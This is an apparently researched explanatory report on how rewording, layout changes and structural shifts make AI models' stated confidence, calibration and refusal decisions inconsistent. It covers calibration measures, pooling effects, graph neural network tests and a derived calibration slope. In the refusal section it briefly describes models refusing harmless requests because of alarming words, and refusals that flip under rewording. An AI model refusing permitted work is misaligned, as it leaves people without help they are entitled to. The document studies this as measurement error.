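# Changes of form that leave content unchanged but make AI models' confidence and safety behaviour unreliable

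## What counts as a change of form, and how confidence is measured

The same content can reach an AI model in many forms. Two people may word a question differently, a developer may change the layout of a prompt (the text a model receives), and a request may arrive alone or in the middle of a long document. These differences can change the model's answer, its confidence in that answer, and whether it refuses a harmful request, though ideally they would affect none of these. The size of the effect depends on the model, the kind of change and how the effect is measured.

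In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral Large, a language model with 123 billion parameters, a trivia question about the element with the symbol Ti. They kept the question word for word and varied only the accompanying instruction, using ten versions similar to "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question". The model answered titanium every time. When the researchers then asked for the probability that this answer was correct, it gave 1.00 after five of the instructions and 0.00 after the other five.

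Xia and colleagues score robustness as 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across wordings. Stated confidence averaged 0.986 on this score over their four question sets. When they reworded the request for confidence instead, for example by asking for a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely", the average fell to 0.913. But a high score is easy to get, since a model that answered every such request with 95% would score a perfect 1.

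Other studies found different degrees of stability in stated confidence, mostly because they changed different things. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two close wordings, both asking for a number between 0 and 1, on 100 queries to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the two sets of figures correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three reply formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one minus 2 and a pass 0. Correlations between the formats ranged from -0.07 to 0.25. They were low partly because the numbers barely varied, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or higher. But the model was also inconsistent. It passed on 26.8% of the questions where it had stated 90 or more, even though passing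 gives a better expected score only when the chance of being right is below two thirds.

### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a statistical difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, separates two general types. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the set of labels does not, as when a classifier of food photographs is given pictures in a new style. In semantic shift, new classes appear, as when someone uploads a selfie to the food classifier. The classifier should reject the selfie, but a dish pictured in an unfamiliar style still has a correct label.

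Papers define covariate shift and semantic shift differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift more strictly, as a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, and uses "semantic shift" for a changed relationship between input and target. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves "semantic shift" for new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) offers the most useful framing for changes of form. It treats the two shifts as independent axes, where semantic attributes determine the label and covariate attributes can vary without changing it.

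The word "structural" comes from work on graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links. In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) noticed that most tests of graph models under shift varied the features of the nodes and ignored the links. They instead sorted nodes by their place in the graph, so that a model might be trained on heavily linked web pages and tested on obscure ones. In a broader sense that also covers text, a *structural shift* is a change in the form of inputs (layout, length, turns, links) between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is now given. A turn is one message and its reply in a conversation.

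A *content-preserving change* is a change of form that leaves the correct answer, or the correct decision to refuse, unchanged. If $T$ is the change and $y^*(x)$ is the correct response to input $x$, then $y^*(T(x)) = y^*(x)$. Applying such a change to a whole set of inputs produces covariate shift, but covariate shift can also come from a change of content. For example, moving a quiz from geography to chemistry shifts $P(X)$ by changing the questions themselves.

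Not every structural shift preserves content. In a test like that of Bazhenov and colleagues, the obscure pages are different from the training pages, so no two inputs with the same content can be compared. If accuracy drops, the cause may be the unfamiliar pattern of links, or the obscure pages may be harder to classify. A paired design, which tests the same item in both forms, can distinguish between these explanations.

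### Three grades of "unchanged"

Pairing only helps if the content stays the same, and tests differ considerably in how strictly they ensure this. The strictest use *exact* changes, which alter nothing that carries meaning, such as replacing the dash between an option's letter and its text with a colon, or a space with a line break. These changes clearly do not alter the correct answer, so a different response must come from the model or from the measurement.

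A paraphrase is an approximate change of form, because someone has to judge whether the meaning survived, and that judgement can be wrong. Some of the ten instructions that Xia and colleagues used ask for only the answer, while others ask for the shortest possible answer, which is nearly the same request. They concede that bolder rewordings with an identical meaning are hard to build. They used another model, GPT-4o, to decide which answers were equivalent, and two human checkers approved 97.5% and 96.5% of its groupings in a sample. The same issue arises when the answer is reworded. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models two accepted names for the same correct answer to a trivia question, and the models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher on average for the standard name than for the alternative.

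*Additive* changes keep the original words in place and add text around them, either as padding (text that lengthens an input without changing the task) or as extra turns. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) appended between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text to inputs, as a controlled form of what it calls background shift. For a topic classifier, it is reasonable to assume that the added text leaves the correct label unchanged. This assumption is weaker for a request whose danger depends on who is asking and why, because a few added sentences can supply a reason or setting that may change the correct decision. An additive test therefore has to show that the added text is irrelevant to the decision as well as to the topic.

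These grades are not always easy to tell apart, because a change that appears to affect only layout may also change what a prompt means. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the task instruction away from the sentence that a model had to classify. They suggest, but did not test, that this separation may make it unclear whether the model should classify the sentence or continue it.

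### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, write the ideal as

$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $S$ is the confidence score and $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Overconfidence is confidence above accuracy, and underconfidence is the reverse.

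A calibrated model's confidence can change when the form changes. If a new layout makes the model worse at a task, its confidence should fall, and a model that stayed at 80% would be miscalibrated. The titanium case is different because the answer stayed the same. The instruction before that answer cannot change its chance of being right, so it should not change the confidence in it either.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

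$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ their average confidence. Because of the absolute value, ECE is silent about direction, and as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes, a nonzero figure can mix overconfidence with underconfidence.

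ECE can also be perfect for a useless model. Xia and colleagues simulated a predictor that assigns 50% to every answer in a dataset where half the answers are right. Its ECE is 0. Two other measures expose it. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - C_i)^2,$$

with $s_i$ the confidence in answer $i$; lower is better, and the constant predictor scores 0.25. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the ranking of the answers. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the constant predictor scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

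All of these measures need a confidence figure, which can be obtained in several ways. *Verbalized confidence* is a figure the model states in words or numbers when asked. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. A third option is to use the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer. Kim and Kang showed how much these token probabilities depend on the surrounding text. They took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and measured each answer's token probabilities twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and overconfident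 in all 20 with the original prompt.

Average ECE hardly moved, from 0.309 to 0.308, because the error changed sign but stayed about the same size. AUROC, however, rose from 0.568 to 0.757. ECE also depends on how it is calculated. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that normalizing the token probabilities differently shifted ECE by about 0.15 on average, with no change to any model. An ECE difference between two forms therefore means little unless the researchers computed both figures the same way and reported the direction of the error.

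The standard repair for poor calibration is *temperature scaling*. Before a model outputs probabilities it produces a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each option $k$. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With two options and logits of 2 and 0, the first option gets a probability of 88% at temperature $T = 1$ and 73% at $T = 2$. Changing $T$ doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the chosen answer and the accuracy stay the same. Practitioners choose $T$ using labelled data that the model did not train on, but a temperature that suits those data can fail after the data shift.

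### How pooling hides an error

Suppose a model is 80% confident in every answer. It is right 95% of the time when questions come in form A and 65% of the time when they come in form B, and the two forms are equally common.

| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 80% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.070 |
| Form B | 80% | 65% | 0.15 | 0.250 |
| Both pooled | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |

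All the answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, so the pooled ECE is 0. But the model is underconfident by 15 points on form A and overconfident by 15 points on form B, and these errors cancel when the forms are pooled.

The Brier score and AUROC give a hint, but only to someone who knows what to compare them with. A model with the same answers that stated 95% confidence on form A and 65% on form B would have a pooled Brier score of 0.1375 instead of 0.160, and an AUROC of about 0.73 instead of 0.50. Temperature scaling does not help if the logits are as uniform as the confidence, because any $T$ gives both forms the same new confidence, and any improvement in B's calibration is matched by a loss in A's. The pooled score also holds only for an even mix of the two forms. If nine questions in ten came in form B, overall accuracy would be 68% and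 the ECE would rise to 12 points, although the model had not changed.

Those numbers are invented, but *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern in a language model, whose ECE over all subject domains combined was lower than its ECE in most of the individual domains. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) makes the same point about groups of people, since a score can be perfectly calibrated overall and badly calibrated for some groups. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within every group on a list, even where groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives topics as an example of such groups, so that a user with a medical question can trust the score on medical questions. Forms can also serve as groups. In tests of changed form, a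 pooled ECE is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the error within each form is the figure to check.

### Refusals

A decision to refuse can be tested in the same way. If a request is harmful in one wording, it is harmful in any wording that preserves its content, so a model that refuses one version should refuse the others. Hu and colleagues describe refusal as conceptually governed by an implicit estimate of the probability of harm given the prompt, $p(\text{harm} \mid x)$. They treat the refusal of a harmless request, for instance because it contains an alarming word such as "kill", as a case where that estimate is too high.

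This picture is helpful, but a refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines, is still not a confidence score. Suppose a model refuses whenever its estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.70. A rewording that lowers the estimate from 0.71 to 0.69 flips the decision, and so does one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.10. An observer who sees only the decisions can't tell these cases apart, or tell whether the threshold moved instead or the model never formed an estimate at all. So when the refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 90% to 60%, the model has made more wrong decisions, but the fall is not a calibration error of 30 points. The rate is closer to an accuracy, with a target of 100% on requests the model should decline and 0% on the rest. Calibration applies only where a system outputs a probability of harm, as some safety classifiers do (separate models that label prompts or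 responses as safe or unsafe, also called guardrails).

### Evidence on the leading models

Developers of the most capable models publish very little about calibration. GPT-4's technical report included calibration curves (plots of accuracy against confidence), but Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in any of the reports they list for later major releases, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team. Some of these reports include measurements of factual accuracy, but none compares it with the model's confidence. The survey is a one-paragraph appendix to a paper that argues for more calibration testing, and its list ends at GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it does not cover newer models. Companies may also well measure more than they publish.

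Outside research only partly fills this gap. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) isolates form well by keeping each answer from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash fixed and asking for confidence again with two equivalent prompts. But it uses only 99 trivia questions, after dropping one whose answer was disputed. With 99 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the answers were spread evenly over ten bins, the standard error in each bin would be about 13 points.

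The other obstacle is limited access to proprietary models. Xia and colleagues could run only five of their ten confidence methods on GPT-4o, because the rest need the model's internal states or more of its output scores than OpenAI provides. Researchers who want the full set of measurements use open models, often small ones. Kim and Kang's main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Karmakar and Chatterjee's used models with 1 to 8 billion.

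## Graph classifiers tested on differently connected nodes

Limited access is rarely a problem with graph neural networks, because researchers usually train these models themselves and can read every score. A graph neural network predicts a label for each node of a graph from the features of the node and its neighbours. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. A paper's features are the words it contains, and its label is its topic. A paper with ambiguous vocabulary may still be easy to classify if most of the papers it cites are about databases.

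The network computes in layers. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, give the general form of a layer, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = U\Bigl(h_i^{(\ell)},\ \bigoplus_{j \in N(i)} M\bigl(h_i^{(\ell)}, h_j^{(\ell)}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the list of numbers that represents node $i$ after $\ell$ layers (its features when $\ell = 0$), and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, $\bigoplus$ combines the messages regardless of order, for example by summing or averaging, and $U$ merges the result with the node's own numbers. After three layers, a node's numbers depend on everything up to three links away, and a last step turns them into class probabilities. The links are therefore part of the input, and a model trained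 on one kind of neighbourhood may do badly in another.

### Three ways to split a graph

Bazhenov and colleagues turned this into a test that works on any graph. They compute a structural property for every node, rank the nodes by it, train on one half of the ranking and test on both. In the training half, they use 30% of all nodes for training, 10% for choosing the best version of the model and 10% for testing. In the other half, they set aside the 10% of all nodes nearest the cut and test on the remaining 40%, which differ most from the training nodes. They used eight graphs of citations between papers, co-authorship between researchers, and products that people buy together.

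The first property is popularity, measured by PageRank. Imagine a walker who follows links at random and sometimes jumps to a random node instead. A node's PageRank $\pi_i$ is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run, and the whole list of shares satisfies

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,A D^{-1}\pi + \alpha p,$$

where $A$ is the table of links, $D$ holds each node's number of links, $\alpha$ is the chance of a jump and $p$ gives the chance of landing on each node. In ordinary PageRank every entry of $p$ is $1/n$ for $n$ nodes. The model trains on the popular half, as it might in practice, since people tend to label the most visited web pages or most cited papers first.

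For locality, the equation stays the same, but $p$ puts all its weight on one node, so every jump returns the walker to that node. The resulting score, called personalized PageRank, is high for nodes near the starting point. Bazhenov and colleagues started from the most popular node and trained on its surroundings, which imitates a crawler that discovers a network link by link. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) instead draws training nodes at random and test nodes from one small region.

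The third property is density, measured by the local clustering coefficient

$$c_i = \frac{2t_i}{d_i(d_i-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ and $t_i$ the number of links among them. Four neighbours could have six links among them, so if three exist, $c_i$ is 0.5. Each of those links closes a triangle with node $i$. The model trains on nodes with high values. The sparse half contains two very different groups: nodes with a single link, and hubs whose many neighbours mostly have no links to each other.

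*Towards Understanding Link Predictor Generalizability Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) creates similar splits for link prediction, for instance by splitting node pairs by how many neighbours they share.

### Accuracy and uncertainty

The basic model was a three-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design that takes a weighted sum over each node's neighbours. Bazhenov and colleagues measured its uncertainty as the entropy of the class probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. They then measured how well entropy separates shifted nodes from familiar ones using AUROC, the probability that a random shifted node has higher entropy than a random familiar one. They report AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, with 50 as chance.

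| Split | Average loss of accuracy | Largest loss | Average AUROC | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 4.4% | 10.0% | 81 | 68 to 92 |
| Locality | 13.6% | 30.9% | 86 | 66 to 93 |
| Density | 5.5% | 17.1% | 52 | 36 to 82 |

The losses are relative to the starting accuracy. On a graph of computer products, for example, accuracy under the popularity split fell from 92.4% to 83.2%, a drop of 9.2 points and a relative loss of 10.0%.

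The model lost more accuracy under the density split than under the popularity split, yet on average its entropy was almost useless for identifying the shifted nodes. Bazhenov and colleagues attribute this to a known limit of standard graph neural networks, which cannot count triangles. If a model can't detect a change in density, that change won't make it less certain.

This may be only part of the explanation. The same architecture reached an AUROC of 82 on CoraML, a citation network, so it could detect the change there. CoraML also had the largest loss of accuracy under this split. The graph with the smallest loss, 0.1%, had the lowest AUROC, 36, and the rank correlation between loss and AUROC over all eight graphs is about 0.74. Some of the low AUROCs are therefore harmless, since a model that is just as accurate on sparse nodes need not be less certain about them. The worrying case is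 the computer products graph, where accuracy fell from 93.1% to 85.7% but the AUROC was 44, meaning that predictions tended to be slightly more certain for the shifted nodes.

The number of links may matter as much as triangles. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2024) tested how well methods detect nodes with low PageRank and found that many did well only because of how they pass signals along links. In the usual weighting, a link between nodes with $d_i$ and $d_j$ neighbours has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. Suppose every node sends out the value 1 and all the neighbours have four links. A node with 16 links then receives a total of 2, and a node with one link receives 0.5. Any signal comes out stronger at well-linked nodes, whether or not it reflects uncertainty. GCN layers use this weighting too, so it may have inflated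 the popularity result and may also have made the hubs in the sparse half look certain.

### How much comes from the links

Bazhenov and colleagues acknowledge that their splits are artificial, though some resemble natural ones. In a large citation dataset split by publication date, for instance, older papers have higher PageRank because they have had longer to collect citations.

A harder problem is that the nodes in the two halves differ in more than their links. The locality split changed class balance most and also caused the largest losses. A model trained in one region of a citation network has few training examples for some topics, and would do worse on those topics even if links followed the same pattern everywhere. The popularity split left class balance nearly unchanged on the three graphs examined, so its smaller loss is better evidence that structure has an effect.

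The ranking of the three splits by difficulty also depends on where the experimenter places the cut. When the familiar part grew from 50% to 90% of the nodes, the average loss under the locality split shrank from 13.6% to 1.0%, because the training nodes covered most regions. Under the density split, the loss grew from 5.5% to 10.6%, because only the most extreme nodes remained in the test.

### Attempts at repair

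Simple methods did best. Mixup, which trains a model on blends of pairs of examples, had the best average rank for accuracy on unpopular nodes. Deep ensembles, which average several copies of a model trained from different random starting points, had the best average rank on sparse nodes. Methods designed specifically to cope with shifts usually ranked lower. However, on the computer products, Mixup's accuracy on unpopular nodes was only 66.8%, compared with 83.2% for the basic model.

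Disagreement between an ensemble's members is another measure of uncertainty. Using it raised the average AUROC under the density split from 54 to 59 on the seven graphs that Bazhenov and colleagues tested. Vieira and colleagues later measured how much ensembles improve the probabilities themselves. They reversed the density split on two other graphs, training on the sparsest neighbourhoods and testing on the densest. Performance fell in this direction too, with average precision (a score for ranking positive cases first) dropping from 0.617 to 0.474 on one graph. On that graph, an ensemble of five models assigned less than 1% more likelihood to the correct answers than a single model did, and on the other graph less than 3% more. The gain is about 20% in classic image benchmarks.

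They call the cause epistemic collapse, meaning that the copies end up with different internal weights but make nearly the same predictions. All the copies fit the training nodes, and message passing makes predictions for neighbouring nodes similar, so the copies have little room to disagree except at nodes poorly connected to the training set. This is compatible with the small improvement in AUROC, which depends only on ranking, because even tiny disagreements can put nodes in a slightly better order.

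Bazhenov and colleagues also changed the architecture to give a node's own features more influence. They replaced one of the three graph layers with an ordinary layer that ignores links, added connections that let information skip a layer, and changed how a node combines its neighbours' messages with its own numbers. The table shows on how many of the seven graphs the new design was better, tied or worse.

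| Split | Accuracy on shifted nodes | Detection of shifted nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 5 better, 2 tied | 7 worse |
| Locality | 3 better, 2 tied, 2 worse | 1 tied, 6 worse |
| Density | 5 better, 2 tied | 4 better, 3 worse |

They describe this as a trade-off in which shifted nodes become harder to detect as a model gets better at handling them. The popularity results clearly support this, but under the density split, accuracy and detection improved together on more than half of the graphs.

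The trade-off isn't always a loss when it does appear. On a graph of computer scientists, the original model scored 93.6% on popular researchers and 90.7% on unpopular ones, with an AUROC of 83. The new design scored 95.4% and 95.0%, and its AUROC fell to 58. A calibrated model should have similar confidence on both groups when its accuracy differs so little between them.

### Detection and calibration

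A model can detect a shift without being calibrated under it. Suppose a model is 95% confident on every familiar node and right on 95% of them, but 94% confident on every shifted node and right on only 70%. Its confidence separates the two groups perfectly, for an AUROC of 100, but it is overconfident by 24 points on the shifted nodes. The detector from Fuchsgruber and colleagues adds a separate score and leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so it can improve detection without changing calibration. Finding individual mistakes is harder still. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), which also studies shifts in homophily (the share of links that join two nodes of the same class), found that generic structural signals barely helped.

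Bazhenov and colleagues do not report calibration error, but Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024) do in *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*. They turned pictures of handwritten digits into graphs by dividing each picture into patches of similar pixels and linking every patch to its nearest neighbours. The task was to classify the whole graph as a digit. They trained only on upright digits and tested on digits rotated before the conversion, which changed the patches and links but not the digit. This paired design holds content fixed far better than splitting nodes does.

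The researchers tested whether more expressive networks, which can tell more graphs apart, are better calibrated. One such network received extra features describing each node's position in the graph. Another was a graph transformer, in which every node can exchange information with every other.

| Network | Accuracy at 10° | ECE at 10° | Accuracy at 40° | ECE at 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 91.8% | 0.059 | 67.9% | 0.245 |
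| Basic with position features | 91.7% | 0.059 | 68.5% | 0.240 |
| Graph transformer | 94.8% | 0.044 | 68.8% | 0.273 |
| Basic with G-ΔUQ | 89.4% | 0.029 | 63.6% | 0.162 |
| Graph transformer with G-ΔUQ | 94.6% | 0.037 | 67.9% | 0.239 |

Position features made almost no difference. The transformer was better calibrated at 10 degrees of rotation and worse at 40, although it was slightly more accurate at both. In an earlier version under the same title, Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2023) found a clearer disadvantage for the transformer at 60 to 180 degrees. Results at those angles are weaker evidence, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so the content changes. The 2024 version stops at 40 degrees for this reason.

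G-ΔUQ, their remedy, gets some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single model. It rests on a technique called anchoring. Instead of an input $x$, the model receives $x - c$ and $c$ side by side, where $c$ is a random reference point, or anchor. No information is lost, since the two parts add up to $x$, but a trained network gives slightly different answers for different anchors. At test time one runs it with $K$ anchors, ten in these experiments, and computes

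$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x - c_k, c_k), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(f(x-c_k,c_k)-\mu\bigr)^2}.$$

The final prediction is $\mu(1-\sigma)$, so an average of 0.90 with a spread of 0.10 becomes 0.81. The formula is meant to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, where the answers will hopefully vary more.

Graphs of different sizes can't meaningfully be subtracted from one another, so Trivedi and colleagues apply the anchors in one of two other ways. They either subtract random values from the node features, or wait until the network has condensed a graph into a single list of numbers and subtract another graph's list. The second option makes only the final classifier random, and it also works with a network that someone else has already trained.

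On the rotated digits, G-ΔUQ lowered the calibration error of both networks at both angles. It also reduced the basic network's accuracy by about 4 points at 40 degrees, though that figure varied by almost 5 points between training runs. The resulting calibration error of 0.162 is still large, but combining G-ΔUQ with an ensemble and position features cut it to 0.059.

Trivedi and colleagues also tested G-ΔUQ on classifying single nodes, using a citation network whose papers were split by their number of links. It reduced ECE on the shifted papers from 0.348 to 0.141 and raised accuracy from 47.0% to 51.8%. A variant of temperature scaling, fitted to unshifted papers, only reduced the ordinary model's ECE to 0.310. Adding other corrections fitted to the same papers to G-ΔUQ had mixed results. One that fits a smooth curve to the confidence scores lowered ECE to 0.098, but Dirichlet calibration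 raised it to 0.356. Choosing between them requires labelled examples from after the shift, which are not always available.

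## A formula for miscalibration when a graph's links change

A temperature that Trivedi and colleagues fitted to unshifted papers barely improved calibration on shifted ones. Abderaouf Bahi gives a mathematical reason for such failures in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, using a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. A single number, the calibration slope $\kappa$, determines whether this classifier becomes overconfident or underconfident on a new graph, by how much, and which temperature would correct it.

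### Deriving the slope

Suppose a graph follows a contextual stochastic block model in which half the nodes belong to class $+1$ and half to class $-1$. Each node has a feature equal to its class label times $r$, plus random noise with variance $v$. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\rho = r^2/v$. Each link joins two nodes of the same class with probability $h$, called the homophily.

The classifier averages the features of a node's neighbours, leaving out the node's own, and multiplies this average by a fixed number $a$ to get a logit. It predicts class $+1$ if the logit is positive.

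Take a node of class $+1$ with $d$ neighbours. On average, a share $h$ of them contribute $+r$ and the rest contribute $-r$, which gives $(2h-1)r$. Individual nodes vary around this value for two reasons. Some have more same-class neighbours than others by chance, which adds a variance of $4h(1-h)r^2$ per neighbour, and feature noise adds $v$. Averaging over $d$ neighbours divides both by $d$, so the logit has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, where

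$$m = a(2h-1)r, \qquad s^2 = \frac{a^2\bigl(4h(1-h)r^2 + v\bigr)}{d}.$$

With enough neighbours the logits follow a bell curve. For nodes of class $-1$ the curve is the same, but centred on $-m$.

Now suppose the classifier produces a logit $t$ above zero. The prediction is right if the node belongs to class $+1$. Since the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule only has to compare the heights of the two curves at $t$. The ratio of the heights gives the odds that the prediction is right:

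$$\frac{e^{-(t-m)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(t+m)^2/2s^2}} = e^{\kappa t}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}.$$

Odds of $e^{\kappa t}$ to 1 correspond to a probability of

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid t) = \frac{e^{\kappa t}}{e^{\kappa t}+1} = \sigma(\kappa t).$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which the classifier also uses to turn its logit into a confidence. Its confidence is therefore $\sigma(t)$, while its chance of being right is $\sigma(\kappa t)$. If $\kappa$ is 1, the two agree at every level of confidence. The classifier is overconfident if $\kappa$ is below 1 and underconfident if $\kappa$ is above 1. Dividing all logits by the temperature $T = 1/\kappa$ removes the error when $\kappa$ is positive.

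Substituting $m$ and $s^2$ gives

$$\kappa = \frac{2d(2h-1)r}{a\bigl(4h(1-h)r^2+v\bigr)}.$$

Calibrating the classifier on the source graph, where homophily is $h_s$, means choosing $a$ so that $\kappa = 1$ there. On a target graph with homophily $h_t$ and the same $d$, the classifier keeps that $a$, and the slope becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t-1)\bigl(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s-1)\bigl(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}.$$

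### A worked example

Suppose source homophily is 0.8 and the signal-to-noise ratio $\rho$ is 1. If target homophily is 0.6, the signal $2h-1$ falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the variance term $1+4h(1-h)\rho$ rises from 1.64 to 1.96. The slope is $(0.2 \times 1.64)/(0.6 \times 1.96)$, or about 0.28, and the correcting temperature is about 3.6. If target homophily is 0.9 instead, the slope is about 1.6 and the temperature about 0.62.

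| Stated confidence | Accuracy at target homophily 0.6 | Accuracy at 0.8 (no change) | Accuracy at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 99% | 78% | 99% | 99.9% |

When homophily falls, the classifier becomes less confident because its logits shrink, but its confidence falls by less than its accuracy. With 20 neighbours per node, a drop in homophily from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers overall accuracy from 98.2% to 73.9%, but average confidence only from 98.2% to 90.5%.

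Noisier features have a similar effect even when homophily stays constant. They raise the variance without changing the signal, so in this model they can only cause overconfidence. Doubling the noise variance at homophily 0.8 gives a slope of 0.62, so predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

The repair fails when homophily is below 0.5. At 0.4 the slope is about -0.28, and predictions at 90% confidence are right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Neighbours now point to the wrong class, so the more strongly they agree, the more likely the prediction is to be wrong. *HoTS* (Tae, Hwang and Lee, 2026), a study of a closely related model, notes that no positive temperature can represent this case. The correct temperature would be negative, which would reverse every prediction.

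### The number of neighbours

Bahi describes the slope as independent of degree, a node's number of neighbours. But the degree $d$ appears in the full expression for $\kappa$, and cancels only if it is the same in both graphs. Otherwise the final formula needs an extra factor $d_t/d_s$, the target degree divided by the source degree. If homophily stays at 0.8 but every node loses half its links, the slope falls to 0.5, and predictions at 90% confidence are right 75% of the time. A target graph with homophily 0.6 and 3.6 times as many links per node would leave the classifier calibrated, because the additional neighbours make up for the weaker signal.

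This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that a single temperature suffices. Bahi proves that separate temperatures for different nodes cannot improve on a single one when every node has the same slope. The proof is sound, but nodes in most graphs have different degrees. By the paper's lemma, a node with 40 neighbours has twice the slope of a node with 20, even on the source graph. A single temperature would then fall between the values that different nodes need, leaving well-linked nodes underconfident and poorly linked ones overconfident. Those errors could partly cancel in a pooled ECE.

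Degree doesn't even disappear from Bahi's formula for a classifier that includes the node's own features in the average. There, if both graphs have the same degree,

$$\kappa = \frac{A(h_t)\,B(h_s)}{A(h_s)\,B(h_t)}, \qquad A(h) = 1+d(2h-1), \quad B(h) = 4dh(1-h)\rho + d + 1.$$

In the worked example, this gives a slope of 0.32 with 20 neighbours and 0.43 with 5. A node's own features are as informative as before, but they matter more when it has few neighbours.

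Tae and colleagues reach a different conclusion about temperatures from almost the same starting point. For two classes, their best temperature is

$$T(h) = \frac{v}{r\bigl(1+\bar d(2h-1)\bigr)},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average degree and $h$ is now the homophily around a particular node. Nodes in mixed neighbourhoods need higher temperatures than nodes among their own kind. Tae and colleagues also prove that if nodes with identical logits need different temperatures, any rule that looks only at logits leaves an avoidable error.

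Their method, HoTS, estimates the homophily around each node and sets the node's temperature from that estimate and the entropy of its prediction. They tested it without a shift on 18 graphs and two types of network. A single temperature reduced average ECE from 0.114 to 0.060, and HoTS reduced it to 0.048. This supports using separate temperatures, but it is little evidence that homophily explains the improvement. A version that used only entropy also scored 0.048, differing from HoTS only in the fourth decimal place.

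Homophily itself is informative, but it is difficult to estimate. When Tae and colleagues computed it from the true labels, it correlated with correctness at 0.38 after they controlled for confidence and degree. In their theory, temperature is roughly proportional to $1/h^\alpha$ with $\alpha = 1$, where $h$ is homophily rescaled so that chance is 0. In simulation, however, the best-fitting $\alpha$ fell from 1.009 to 0.182 as they added noise to the homophily values.

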